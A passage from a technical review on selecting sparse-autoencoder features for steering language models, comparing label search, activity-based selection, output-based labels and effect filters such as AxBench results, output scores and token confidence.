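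Tuning also makes it hard to tell how many of the 20 features were good choices, because the optimizer can set a useless feature's strength close to zero or lower a feature that the label suggested raising. A few good features might produce the whole gain. Checking the tuned strengths would give some indication, as would removing one feature at a time and measuring accuracy again.

A user who asks for more encouraging replies has no set of 500 graded answers for an optimizer to learn from, so the pipeline has to choose feature strengths some other way, and poor features would do more damage. Farhang and colleagues also made only one selection per task, so their results don't show whether Claude would write the same ten concepts on a second run.

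### Searching for a language's name

Selecting features by their labels can give very different results from selecting them by their activity, even for a concept as definite as a language. In *Sparse Autoencoders as a Tool for Steering the Output Language*, Zwirner, Hu and colleagues looked for features specific to German, French, Spanish, Chinese and Japanese in Gemma 2 2B. In one method, they used a program to identify the language of each text on which a feature was most active, then assigned the feature to the most common language. In the other, they searched the Neuronpedia labels for the names of the languages.

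Classifying the texts identified hundreds of features in some layers, too many to steer with. Zwirner and colleagues therefore used the label search to find one feature for each language.

The first method is loose, which explains part of the difference. It would count a feature for legal phrases as Spanish if the feature's top texts happened to be mostly Spanish. The program also classified each whole text, even though the feature might be active on only one name or number in it. Zwirner and colleagues suggest giving more weight to the tokens on which the feature is active. The label search is too strict, since it misses any Spanish feature whose label describes only the topic. The study did not measure how many features both methods selected.

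They steered only with the features from the label search. In a translation task, they measured how often the output was in the intended language.

| Language | Output in the right language | Layer of the chosen feature |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 77% | 20 |
| French | 74% | 20 |
| Chinese | 74% | 20 |
| German | 14% | 23 |
| Japanese | 4% | 23 |

The outputs were mostly incoherent, even when the language was right. Zwirner and colleagues had already tuned the strength for each language, so a poor setting probably doesn't explain the failures in German and Japanese. An earlier method that changes individual neurons got the same model to produce Japanese 34% of the time, which suggests that the chosen Japanese feature was a poor one. The layer may also have mattered, since both failures came from layer 23 of a model whose last layer is 25, leaving little of the network to act on the change.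 With only five languages this could be a coincidence, but a feature's label still doesn't show whether its layer is a good place to steer.

Features for languages should be easy to find by searching labels because a label is likely to include the language's name. A feature for "encouraging" may be harder to find because the word has many near-synonyms and the label might mention only exclamation marks.

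Zwirner and colleagues thought better feature selection was the most important improvement to make. Other evidence also favors looking at activity, since Jørgensen and Hansen got better steering from features they matched to tagged texts than from features whose labels they took from Neuronpedia. Activity and labels can also be used together. Templeton and colleagues usually started with a short prompt about the concept, found the features most active on it, and used the labels to see what each one represented. On the word "Bridge" in "The Golden Gate Bridge", the top five included features for that bridge, for the word "bridge" in several languages, and for landmarks such as Machu Picchu. A person can check five features much more carefully than a list drawn from millions of labels.

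### How many features to take

The most detailed evidence on how to use the ranked list comes from *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Jiang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which used features to find texts with a given property, such as replies that express empathy, rather than to steer a model. The researchers searched the labels of Goodfire's dictionary for Llama 3.3 70B, one of the two dictionaries Auto Steer used, and scored each text by how active the matching features were on it. For comparison, they had a language model write example phrases with the property and used ordinary embeddings to find texts similar to those phrases.

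The table gives some of the largest gains and losses from using features. A score of 1 means that every text with the property ranked above every text without it.

| Property wanted | Label of the top feature | Ordinary search | Feature search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reply repeats itself | "Model is stuck in a repetitive output loop" | 0.13 | 0.53 |
| User includes emojis | "Emoji and special Unicode characters used for emotional expression" | 0.07 | 0.48 |
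| Reply is brief | "Instructions requesting brief or concise responses" | 0.66 | 0.43 |
| User asks for humor | "Discussion or requests for humorous content" | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Reply adopts a persona | "The model attempting to establish or maintain a specific identity or role" | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Text expresses anger | "Aggressive or hostile actions being actively carried out" | 0.46 | 0.18 |

Across six collections of texts, feature search did better on average than ordinary search for model replies, reasoning and short stories, worse for users' prompts, and about the same for the other two. It did better at finding repetition because it returned texts that repeated themselves, while ordinary search returned texts about loops and repetition.

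Several of the failures have labels that seem to fit well. Each score depends on all the features in the search, so the top feature may not be the cause of the failure. For brevity, though, the label describes instructions to be brief, and such a feature could be active on the instruction but inactive on the short reply. When a request is about behavior, label search could easily select a feature for the instruction instead of the behavior. This mistake may do less harm in steering, because a model that responds as if someone had asked for brevity might well be brief.

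Jiang and colleagues could adjust how weight was divided between the top-ranked features and those further down. Putting almost all the weight on the top features gave poor results on all six collections, which they attribute to labels being "fine-grained and imprecise". Having a language model select and reorder the relevant features improved results only slightly. Similarly, most of the performance in the search of Brazilian medical codes came from the search itself.

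For steering, it can also help to look beyond the top-ranked features. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) compared features for sentiment in Gemma 2 2B with a direction trained to tell positive text from negative. Most of the features closest to that direction ranked near the top when the researchers selected features by activity, but several ranked low. The researchers attribute this to one concept being split across several features, some of which are only weakly active but still steer well.

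Selecting more features is riskier in steering than in search. The three top features for repetition in Jiang and colleagues' study had nearly identical labels. A search can combine all three and lose little if one is poor. If a steering pipeline applies all three at full strength and their directions are similar, the total change to the model's activations could be almost three times as large as intended. The pipeline would need to divide the strength among them or keep only one.

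Expanding the request into several phrases is another way to cope with imprecise labels. Jiang and colleagues did this to group news articles by topic, sentiment, time frame or writing style. A language model turned each goal into key phrases, such as "sports" and "politics" for "news topic", and they used the features with the 100 closest labels to each phrase. This separated the articles well on all four aspects, but they couldn't find a combination of phrases and number of labels that worked for grouping tweets by sentiment or emotion. They suggest that a dictionary might have many more features for one emotion, such as sadness, than for another.

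They tested how the number of phrases affects results only for ordinary text search, where 18 phrases worked best on average with OpenAI's embeddings, so it is unclear how much expansion helps a label search. A steering pipeline could expand "encouraging" into "praise", "reassurance" and "patience", but it would still have to narrow down the matching features because it couldn't raise hundreds at once.

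Expanding the query doesn't help if the dictionary lacks the concept. In one test, Jiang and colleagues mixed a few Croatian texts into a larger collection. A dictionary of 16,000 features for Gemma 2 2B had no label containing "Croatian" or "Slavic".

### Rewording the request

Apparently no one has published a test of whether paraphrased requests lead a label search to the same features. Repeating a request word for word should give the same ranking, because the embedding model and the labels stay the same. The selection could still vary if a language model expands the request or makes the final choice. Rewording the request is more likely to change the ranking because it changes the request's embedding, and nearly identical labels will have such similar scores that a small change could reorder them. In the search of astronomy captions, rewording a specific query made the results moderately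 worse, and making it vague made them much worse.

Wording should arguably matter less for pipelines that select features from examples. To find features for personality traits such as extraversion, Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *Mechanistic Knobs in LLMs*, had a language model write pairs of texts describing the same situation, one with behavior typical of the trait and one with the opposite. They kept features that were active much more often in one set of texts than in the other. Features unrelated to the trait should be active about equally often in both sets, and the researchers argue that sparsity also protects the selection from noise in the examples. If they are right, a pipeline like Auto Steer's could be fairly stable when a language model writes new examples of the same behavior. Rewording the request could still change which behavior the examples show.

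Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, measured how much paraphrasing a sentence changes a model's active features. Karne had Claude Opus 4.6 reword 300 English sentences, then compared the features active in Gemma 3 27B at the last token of each version. The overlap averaged 0.63 on the Jaccard index, the same formula as Hooper's measure. At that overlap, two versions with 15 active features each would share 11 or 12.

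This figure doesn't apply to label search, which never runs the request through the model being steered. It is more relevant to methods like that of Templeton and colleagues, which start from the features active on a short prompt. But it covers all the active features, and the few a researcher would choose might be either more or less stable.

Labels can also fail when the language changes. Karne selected features whose labels described a meaning and which were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. These features were inactive on the Serbian version up to four times as often as on an English rewording, and their labels didn't indicate this. A user who searches English labels could therefore choose a feature that fits the request but is often inactive on Serbian text with that meaning. Steering with it might still work, because steering adds the feature's direction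 whether or not the feature is active. Farhang and colleagues tuned their combinations only on English questions, but these carried over very well to Portuguese and helped somewhat in Japanese and Chinese.

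## When a feature's label does not predict what steering it does

A feature's label describes the texts that activate it, so raising a feature chosen by its label may not make the model write what was requested. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and financial competition. Raising it made the model write about war. The feature seems to represent war in a business or social setting, as in "trade war" or "bidding war", which would explain both results. Someone who raised it to help with business writing could end up with a model that writes about war.

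Training a sparse autoencoder doesn't take into account how later layers use a feature's direction, so it doesn't ensure that a feature's label will match the effect of steering it.

A label can fail to predict the effect of steering because it misdescribes the texts that activate the feature. More varied texts would help correct that mistake. The label can also describe those texts correctly while the feature has an effect on the output that the label doesn't suggest, which only examining the output can reveal.

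### Neurons in 2023 and bias features in 2024

Before feature dictionaries became common, researchers labeled neurons, the individual units of a network. In 2023 OpenAI researchers had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older and much smaller model. Each label came with a score for how well GPT-4 could use it to predict the neuron's activity. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues tested 300 labels with scores of at least 0.8, which only 0.6% of neurons reached.

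Even these labels described the activating texts poorly. On average, 64% of the words and phrases that fit a label activated its neuron, and 50% of those that activated the neuron fit the label. One neuron labeled "days of the week" was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". GPT-4's scores didn't reflect such errors because they were based on only ten texts per neuron, including the five that activated it most. Those texts would rarely include a word that fit the label but didn't activate the neuron.

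Huang and colleagues then tested whether the labels predicted effects. In one task, the model completed sentences such as "The capital of Canada is". They replaced the values of neurons labeled for locations with the values from a run on a different prompt. If those neurons carried the location, the answer should have changed to match the other prompt. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels changed answers about as often as choosing them at random. Labels for numbers did better than chance. On every task, choosing neurons by their measured activity on the relevant words worked much better than choosing them by label.

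This is a warning about labels, but it doesn't give an error rate for dictionary features, which are meant to be easier to describe than neurons.

Anthropic's *Evaluating feature steering* (2024) tested 29 Claude features from a dictionary, all related to social bias or political ideology. Steering many of them had the effect their labels suggest. Within the moderate range of strengths, raising "pro-life and anti-abortion stance" increased the model's choice of anti-abortion answers by 50%, and raising "left-wing political ideologies" reduced it by 47%. But raising the pro-life feature also increased anti-immigration answers by about 22%, while steering a feature specifically about immigration changed them by only 4%.

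The result for "gender bias awareness" is more worrying for a tool that picks features by label. Raising this feature increased the model's gender bias score by 10% and its age bias score by 13%. A user who asked for a less biased model could easily get this feature, which would make the model more biased. Anthropic points out that its automatic labels describe the topic of the texts that activate a feature, but not the direction of the feature's effect. It also suggests that the model may have overemphasized gender in its answers and that the test counted this as bias.

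The 29 features came from a few related topics, so they can't show how common such surprises are. In a small preliminary test, changing the prompt also had side effects, comparable to those of steering. Two features labeled for neutrality and for multiple perspectives tended to reduce bias in all nine categories tested, as a user would have hoped from their labels.

### A coffee feature that is active on coffins

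In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) looked for failures of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B. They used public dictionaries with about 32,000 features for each of the model's 32 layers, and labels written by OpenAI's o4-mini.

Steering with some features does what their labels suggest. The layer 18 feature "Mentions of coffee and related terms" is active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. When the model continued the opening "My favorite drink is", raising this feature changed the drink from a margarita to coffee. More abstract features also behaved as labeled, including one for regret, mourning and sadness that turned cheerful openings into sad stories.

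A feature in layer 29 labeled "references to coffee" is active on "coffee shop" but also on "coffin". When Ronge and colleagues reduced its activation and gave the model a sentence about five people lowering something at a funeral, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin", the word it had used without steering. The feature therefore seems to represent the token "coff" rather than the drink. Similarly, a feature labeled for Morocco is active on "morsel" and "morals". A third, labeled "references to exposure to hazards or influential experiences", is also active on exposure in photography, and reducing its activation made the model avoid the word "exposure" when describing camera settings.

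In all three cases, the effect of steering fits the feature's activity quite well, but the label is wrong. Coffee is a far more common subject than coffins, so a labeling model could see dozens of excerpts without one that ruled out coffee as the feature's meaning. Testing a few words, as ConceptViz allows, would probably catch this kind of mistake if someone thought to try "coffin".

Features with identical labels can also behave differently. Ronge and colleagues found more than 150 features across the 32 layers with "coffee" in their labels. Three of these, in layers 6, 19 and 29, have the same label, "references to coffee", yet they are active on different words in a passage about coffee and have different effects when steered. Some difference in effect is expected because the features are in different layers. In the same experiments, steering in early layers tended to make the output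 chaotic, steering in late layers tended to do little, and steering in the middle layers worked best. A label search can't distinguish the three features, because identical labels match any request equally well.

Small differences between labels were not much more informative. Layer 18 has five features for coffee or drinks, with labels that mention wine, cafés or cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues wrote ten terms to suit each label, such as "WiFi" for café culture, and measured how active all five features were on each set. The feature with the matching label was the most active on only two of the five sets, and one match would be expected by chance. The feature for "drinks, particularly wine and coffee" was inactive on the word "coffee" alone but active after "cup of", even in "cup of poison". Another feature in the model, labeled for climate change, is active on 97% of tokens.

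The clearest mismatch between activity and effect is in a feature labeled "references to pigeons and airborne topics", which is active on "Racing Pigeon". When the researchers asked the model to complete "An example for a bird is", the unsteered model named a hummingbird. With the feature raised, it named the American robin at all three strengths they tried. The feature may represent birds more broadly than its label suggests, or steering may simply have made the model switch from the hummingbird to its next most likely answer. Steering with a random direction of the same size would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

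A feature's effect can also change with steering strength. A tennis feature changed the model's favorite sport from baseball to soccer at a strength of 1 and to tennis at 2. A feature for the health effects of coffee led the model to choose coffee at a strength of 5, but at 6 its first choice was hot tea. Someone who tested either feature at only one strength could have drawn the wrong conclusion about what it does.

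Ronge and colleagues chose these cases by hand and state that they lacked the resources for a representative test, so the cases can't be used to estimate a failure rate. Each steering example is a short continuation generated with a fixed random seed, and another seed might have produced a different bird. Ronge and colleagues argue that a method intended for safety-critical use should not have failures this easy to find. That is a fair standard for safety, but a user who wants friendlier replies needs to know how often labels mislead.

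### A disclaimer feature that removes disclaimers

A single feature can also have different effects at different strengths. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B that they had labeled "AI self-disclaimer". The texts that activated it most strongly typically began by saying that the model had no personal thoughts or emotions. They steered with the feature while asking eight questions such as "Are you sentient?", and collected 96 replies at each strength. The strengths look large because this model's activity is large, and a strength of 500 is about a third of the activity's average size on the prompts.

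| Strength | Replies with a disclaimer | Replies without heavy repetition |
|---|---|---|
| −1000 | 3% | 29% |
| −500 | 73% | 90% |
| 0 (unsteered) | 88% | 93% |
| +500 | 34% | 13% |
| +1000 | 0% | 0% |

Raising the feature removed most of the disclaimers, although going by its label it should have produced more, or at least no fewer. At +500 the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and one reply described it as "deep in contemplation and introspection". At +1000 it kept repeating the same contemplative phrases.

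The last column weakens this example considerably, because only 12 of the 96 replies at +500 were free of heavy repetition. The commonly used automatic check for broken text, which looks for very short outputs and immediate repetition of a word or character, flagged none of the 96. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen caught the problem by also measuring how varied the vocabulary was. A study that relies on the simpler check alone could mistake a damaged model for one with a new style.

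A similar feature in Gemma 2 2B is a clearer example. Its label also mentions AI disclaimers, along with comparisons to humans. Moderately lowering the feature reduced the share of replies with a disclaimer from 97% to 61%, a drop in the direction expected from the label. But the model also began to call itself "we", a change the label doesn't mention. It did this in 6% of replies before steering and in all of them afterward, while the text remained as varied as normal.

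It is less clear how much of the Qwen result to blame on labeling from activating texts. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen later had Claude Opus 4.7 label the feature again from four of the texts that activated it most. In two independent attempts, it described introspective self-reflection and didn't mention disclaimers. That description would have predicted the contemplative voice much better, so at least part of the surprise came from choosing one label over another that fit the same texts. When Claude labeled the steered outputs instead, it also noted that the contemplative style spread to any topic, including recipes and flat tires, which the activating texts couldn't show.

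### Why a screen of fifty features found nothing more

Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen looked for other features with a second, fluent effect among the 50 Qwen features that best distinguished introspective replies of a certain style from other text. They generated 12,000 texts at five steering strengths. They had decided in advance that a feature would pass if, at some strength, it lost its characteristic words while the text stayed coherent. One feature passed, but its outputs were strings of words separated by commas. Of the rest, 11 broke down, and 38 either changed steadily in one direction or barely changed.

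The researchers don't conclude that such features are rare. On Qwen, strengths high enough to change the style had already reduced vocabulary variety to between 16% and 46% of normal, leaving little fluent text in which a second effect could appear. The rule also could not have detected the original disclaimer feature, whose characteristic words became more common at +500 rather than less common. Part of the rule's coherence test measured how predictable the text was to the unsteered model, which favors repetitive text over a real change of style.

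They also searched more generally for large changes in vocabulary and had language models review the ten most promising results. The models rejected all ten as broken text. The disclaimer feature's result ranked second in that search, so it was presumably among those rejected. The Gemma feature is therefore the only solid example, and nobody has run the same screen on Gemma or on Llama, which stays fluent over a wider range of steering strengths.

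### Three features that matter together

Each label describes a single feature, but a pipeline often returns several. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested the Qwen disclaimer feature together with one labeled for philosophy of mind and one for wonder and the cosmos. When they lowered any one of them to −500, the model could still do unrelated tasks, such as writing a recipe for tomato soup or explaining how to change a tire. When they lowered all three to −500, the model kept the layout of a recipe but filled it with invented words and codes, even though none of the labels relates to soup. One recipe began "BASIC TOMOATO SOUP RECIOPLEY".

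Together, the three directions moved the model's activity almost twice as far as a single feature at the same strength, so their effect could be due to the size of the change alone. To test this, the researchers ran several comparisons at a similar total size and counted how many outputs contained the invented codes.

| What they changed in Qwen | Outputs with invented codes |
|---|---|
| The three features together | 7 of 72 |
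| The philosophy feature alone, at double strength | 1 of 90 |
| Random directions | 6 of 2,400 |
| Five other sets of three features | 0 of 360 |

Random directions almost never produced the codes, so size alone doesn't explain them. The other sets of three also did a lot of damage, but of a different kind. The comparison with the single feature is less certain because the counts are small. On Llama, a single feature at matched size damaged 3 of 24 outputs on unrelated tasks and three features damaged 5 of 24, so the extra size may account for most of the difference there.

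Checking each feature separately isn't enough for a tool that returns five features by default, as Goodfire's comparison function did. Five features that are harmless individually could still be harmful together, so the test has to apply them together and include a few tasks unrelated to the request.

### Writing labels from the output

If a feature's activity is a poor guide to its effect, an obvious fix is to describe the feature by its effect instead. Ronge and colleagues note that Templeton and colleagues had already reported in a footnote that a feature's activity on a prompt predicted the effect of switching it off much less well than an estimate that accounted for the feature's decoder direction.

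Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested two inexpensive ways to write labels from the output. One uses the table of weights U that the model applies at its last layer to give every token in its vocabulary a score. Applying the same table to the feature's direction d gives

w = U · norm(d)

where norm is the model's usual rescaling step. The tokens with the highest values in w are the ones the feature promotes most directly, and those with the lowest values are the ones it suppresses. A language model reads the top and bottom 50 and writes a label. This takes a single multiplication per feature and no text at all. The other way is to raise the feature on 32 short passages, record which tokens' scores change most on average, and write the label from those. It takes slightly more computation but includes the work of the later layers, which the multiplication skips.

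They compared these labels with ordinary ones on 9,600 features drawn at random from dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-2 small, and on 2,560 neurons from a chat version of Llama. Random sampling makes the results much better evidence about typical features than hand-picked cases. In the input test, a language model read the label and wrote five sentences that should activate the feature and five that shouldn't. The label passed if the first five activated the feature more on average. In the output test, a language model read the label and three sets of text, one produced by steering the labeled feature and two by steering random features, and had to pick the set that came from the labeled feature. A random guess would be right a third of the time.

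Ordinary labels generally did better on the input test, and output-based labels did better on the output test, often by wide margins of up to 15% to 30%. Combining the two kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests. For Gemma's features, this beat the best single method by 6% to 10%.

The improved labels are still far from reliable. Their scores on the output test reached about 66% for features from a layer's full activity, the kind most steering tools use, but only 45% to 50% for features from one component of the layer. The test was also fairly easy because the wrong answers came from random features rather than near-duplicates.

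Gur-Arieh and colleagues also compared the input and output labels of 100 features by hand. The two labels were similar for 41 features. For 23, the output label was a broader version of the input label, and for another 23, the labels described different aspects that made sense together, such as business and war. The labels of the remaining 13 had no clear relation. The comparison included only labels that had passed both tests, so mismatches are probably more common among features in general.

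Output-based labels can also make neglected features usable. Neuronpedia lists some of Gemma's features as never active, so they have no ordinary label to search. The researchers tried to activate such features with prompts based on the output evidence. They succeeded with 62% of those they tried from the layers' full activity, but only 9% of those from the single component.

Two limits of the method matter for requests about tone. The labels depend on individual tokens, so they may miss features whose effect is hard to express in single words. A feature for encouragement might promote "great" and "congratulations", which would make it easy to label, but a feature for patient explanation may not favor any particular words. The method also didn't separate what a feature promotes from what it suppresses, so a label could name the right topic but the wrong direction, as "gender bias awareness"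 did.

Research on image models has gone further by having a model describe the effect of steering directly. In *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026) gave a blank white picture to a model that reads both images and text, raised one feature in the part that processes images, asked the model what it saw, and used the answer as the feature's label.

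To test a label, they had an image generator draw pictures from it and measured how often such a picture activated the feature more than a random photo did. On Gemma 3, pictures drawn from steering-only labels did so 68% of the time, compared with 72% to 79% for ordinary labels, which are based on the five images that activated the feature most. Showing the model those five images while steering gave the best result, 79% to 84%. Ordinary labels sometimes named a bird when the feature represented the branches behind it, because the two often appear together. Steering also helped with this mistake, which is much like the one about coffins, because labels from a blank picture can't pick up that association.

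All of their measures test what activates a feature, so they don't show that the new labels predict steering any better. When the steering label and the ordinary label for a feature were similar, the ordinary label tended to score higher, so a steering tool might benefit from comparing a feature's input and output labels and testing the feature before use if they disagree. Such a tool would also need evidence that searching output-based labels leads to better feature selections for a user's request, which no one seems to have measured.

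## Choosing features by measured effect and by tagged text

A pipeline can filter features by their effect without describing that effect in words. It can raise each feature on a short test prompt, measure how much the output changes, and discard the features that change it little. Another way to improve on automatic labels is to match features to tags that people have put on real texts. Researchers have tested both approaches on the AxBench benchmark, though with different concepts.

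### How AxBench scores steering

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) compared steering with more ordinary ways of controlling a model, such as prompting and fine-tuning. They used two layers each of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept was the Neuronpedia label of a feature in that layer's dictionary.

The benchmark has two tasks. In detection, a method has to separate texts that contain a concept from texts that don't, including some that use a related word in a different sense. In steering, the model answers general instructions while the method tries to work the concept into the answers. A language model then gives each answer a 0, 1 or 2 for how well it includes the concept (C), how closely it relates to the instruction (I) and how fluent it is (F). The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings:

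S = 3 / (1/C + 1/I + 1/F)

If any rating is 0, the score is 0. An answer rated 2, 2 and 1 scores 1.5, but one rated 2, 2 and 0 scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 1.33. A feature that makes every answer about its own topic therefore scores 0 if the answer ignores the question. For each concept, Wu and colleagues tried 14 strengths on five instructions and tested the best one on five other instructions.

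The table gives averages over the four layers. For detection, 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. Steering scores run from 0 to 2.

| Method | Detection | Steering |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Dictionary feature with the matching label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Dictionary feature that best detects the concept | 0.917 | 0.157 |

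LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of extra weights. Difference in means subtracts the model's average activity on texts without the concept from its average on texts with it, and uses the result to steer the model. Even this simple method beat the dictionary features, and prompting scored more than five times as high as those features.

The last row matters most for feature selection. Wu and colleagues used 144 example texts per concept to find the feature whose activity best separated texts with the concept from texts without it. The feature chosen this way detected the concept far better than the feature with the matching label, but it steered the model slightly worse. A pipeline that picks features by their activity on examples could therefore choose a feature that detects a concept very well but fails to change the model's behavior.

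AxBench is easier than a real request in one way, because every concept comes from a feature's label and so has at least one candidate feature. The low scores mostly reflect the difficulty of getting the intended effect from a given feature, and a method that also had to find the feature could do worse. Wu and colleagues attribute the low scores partly to the labels, which tend to describe single tokens and miss more abstract concepts.

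### The output score

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that AxBench made dictionaries look worse than they are by steering with unsuitable features. Their test starts with a list, L, of the 20 tokens that a feature promotes most directly. These are the tokens with the highest values in w = U · norm(d), the same multiplication that Gur-Arieh and colleagues used to write labels.

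The input score measures whether the feature is active on those same tokens. From each of 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature, Arad and colleagues take the token with the highest activation. If T is the collection of these tokens, the score is the share of them that are in L:

S_in = (number of tokens in T that are also in L) / (number of tokens in T)

The output score measures whether raising the feature makes the model more likely to write the tokens in L. The model receives the neutral opening "In my experience," and computes a probability for every possible next token. The researchers find the token in L that ranks highest, note its rank r and probability p, and calculate

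P = (1 − r/V) · p

where V is the number of tokens in the vocabulary. They then raise the feature a great deal, repeat the calculation, and subtract:

S_out = P(steered) − P(unsteered)

When the token ranks near the top of a very large vocabulary, r/V is close to zero, so the score is roughly the increase in the token's probability.

A feature in layer 22 of Gemma 2 2B that promotes "hair" has an output score of 0.81. At a suitable strength, it made the model continue "She saw a" by describing a girl in the crowd whose hair was a mess. A feature in layer 8 that promotes "primary" has an input score of 0.82 and an output score of almost zero. It had no useful effect at moderate strengths, and at a high strength it made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary".

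Scoring one feature takes about six seconds on a single graphics processor, so a dictionary of 16,000 features would take a little over a day. Developers would need to do this only once because the score doesn't depend on the request. Every run of the pipeline would then discard the same features, which should help consistency. But a high output score shows only that a feature pushes the model strongly toward that feature's content. The "hair" feature passes easily but would be useless for encouraging beginners, so the pipeline still has to find which remaining features fit the request.

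The score could also discard features needed to meet a request about tone, because it depends on 20 tokens and the single word that follows a neutral opening. A feature for patient explanation might change a whole answer without making any particular next word much more likely.

### Why high input and output scores rarely coincide

Arad and colleagues scored 100 random features from every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third, the pattern reversed. Features in the layers between scored low on both.

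A likely reason is that the model starts from the current token and ends by predicting the next one. An early feature for "primary" helps register that the word is present, and many layers still have to process it. Raising the feature resembles inserting the word, which explains why "school" followed. A late feature that promotes "hair" has to be active just before the word appears, so it usually activates on other words. A label based on those words could easily miss what the feature does, even though the feature is better for steering than the early one.

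The few features that score high on both scores often steer toward a word that commonly accompanies the expected one. Raising a feature whose top token is "contact" made the model write "lenses" repeatedly, and raising one for "missions" produced "statement". The output scores are high because these words are on the features' lists of 20 tokens, but repeated "lenses" would not satisfy a user who wanted text about contact.

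### How much the filter helps

In their first test, Arad and colleagues counted how many of a feature's own 20 tokens appeared in each short continuation. The average was 0.5 to 0.6 with no filter. Dropping features with output scores below 0.01 removed about 60% of them and raised the average by around 0.4. Raising the threshold to 0.9 brought the average to between 1.1 and 1.4. Removing the same number of features at random did not help. The test is somewhat circular because it counts the same tokens that the output score uses.

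AxBench is more independent because its judge looks for the concept in the label. The table compares steering scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Dictionary features, as reported in AxBench | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| Dictionary features, rerun by Arad and colleagues | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| The rerun with only output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA, as reported in AxBench | 0.602 | 0.580 |
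| Prompting, as reported in AxBench | 1.075 | 1.072 |

The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement by comparing the third row with the first. Part of that gain came from the rerun, which used a new sample of instructions and a different judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Compared with the rerun's unfiltered scores, the filter raised the average by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31. These are still useful gains for such a simple check. The comparison with LoRA is less certain because LoRA's scores come from the original judge.

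The filtered average also leaves out every concept whose feature failed the filter. Suppose a filter keeps 40% of concepts and those score 0.55 on average. If the tool does nothing for the other 60%, the average over all requests is 0.22, lower than the 0.29 that unfiltered features scored at layer 20. For the requests it can't steer well, the tool could tell the user that it has no suitable feature, or add the request to the prompt. Either would be better than steering with a feature known to do little, but the filter doesn't make those requests any easier to fulfill by steering.

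### Token confidence

Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, proposed a measure that ignores which tokens a feature promotes. It looks only at how much the feature changes the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens. If p₁ to p_k are the k highest probabilities, then

C_k = −(log p₁ + log p₂ + … + log p_k) / k

A lower value means more confidence. The measure for a feature is the change when the feature is raised:

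ΔC_k = C_k(steered) − C_k(unsteered)

The researchers got the best results with k = 1, which uses only the most likely token. If raising a feature increases that token's probability from 0.2 to 0.8, ΔC is about −1.4. If raising another feature lowers the probability from 0.2 to 0.05, ΔC is about +1.4. Both features would be candidates, because the method looks for large changes in either direction.

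| Features used for steering | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen 2.5 3B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection by effect | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Chosen by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Chosen by token confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

Wang and colleagues report that token confidence improves on the output score by an average of 52.5%, but this figure is the average difference in percentage points between the two methods' gains over the unselected scores. Token confidence raised those scores by 146%, 133% and 104% on the three models, while the output score raised them by 75%, 70% and 80%. The resulting scores were 41%, 37% and 13% higher with token confidence than with the output score, or about 30% higher on average.

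Even 30% may be too high. For each dictionary, the researchers formed several sets of features with large changes in confidence, some containing only one to five features, tested them on AxBench and kept the best. Small sets have noisy averages, so the best set's score will be partly due to luck. The advantage also varied across the 15 combinations of five dictionary designs and three models. Selecting by output score did better in three of them, in one case by 0.39 to 0.14.

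Coverage is a larger problem here than with the output score. Five features can show that a dictionary contains some features that steer well, but hardly any requests would be about those five concepts.

### Good labels and good steering

Wang and colleagues mainly asked whether dictionaries with more interpretable features are better for steering. They trained 90 dictionaries and scored each one's interpretability by how well its labels predicted which new excerpts activate its features. They then checked, for every pair of dictionaries, whether the more interpretable one also steered better.

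Their statistic, Kendall's τ, is the share of dictionary pairs in which interpretability and steering rank the two dictionaries the same way, minus the share in which they rank them oppositely, adjusted for ties. It was 0.30 before they selected features by effect, so the more interpretable dictionary steered better in about 65% of pairs. After they selected features by token confidence, τ fell to 0.08 (about 54% of pairs), which is not statistically distinguishable from zero.

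That result compares whole dictionaries. The interpretability scores still came from random features, so they don't show whether the selected features had good labels. A more direct test was to steer with only the 10% of features whose labels scored best. Compared with using all the features, this lowered the steering score by 35% on Gemma 2 2B and 19% on Gemma 2 9B, but raised it by 10% on Qwen.

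A pipeline therefore shouldn't treat an accurate label as a sign that a feature will steer well, but it still needs the label, or some substitute, to identify what the feature represents. Wang and colleagues also found many features that have high interpretability scores and steer strongly. A reasonable design would search for features that fit the request and then drop those with little measured effect.

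### Matching features to Stack Exchange tags

Jørgensen and Hansen replaced the automatic labels with tags from Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. Someone who posts about baseball might add the tags "baseball" and "mlb". The researchers ran posts from 11 forums, including ones on cooking, law, physics and sports, through Gemma 2 9B. They then looked for matches between tags and features in dictionaries of about 131,000 features at two layers.

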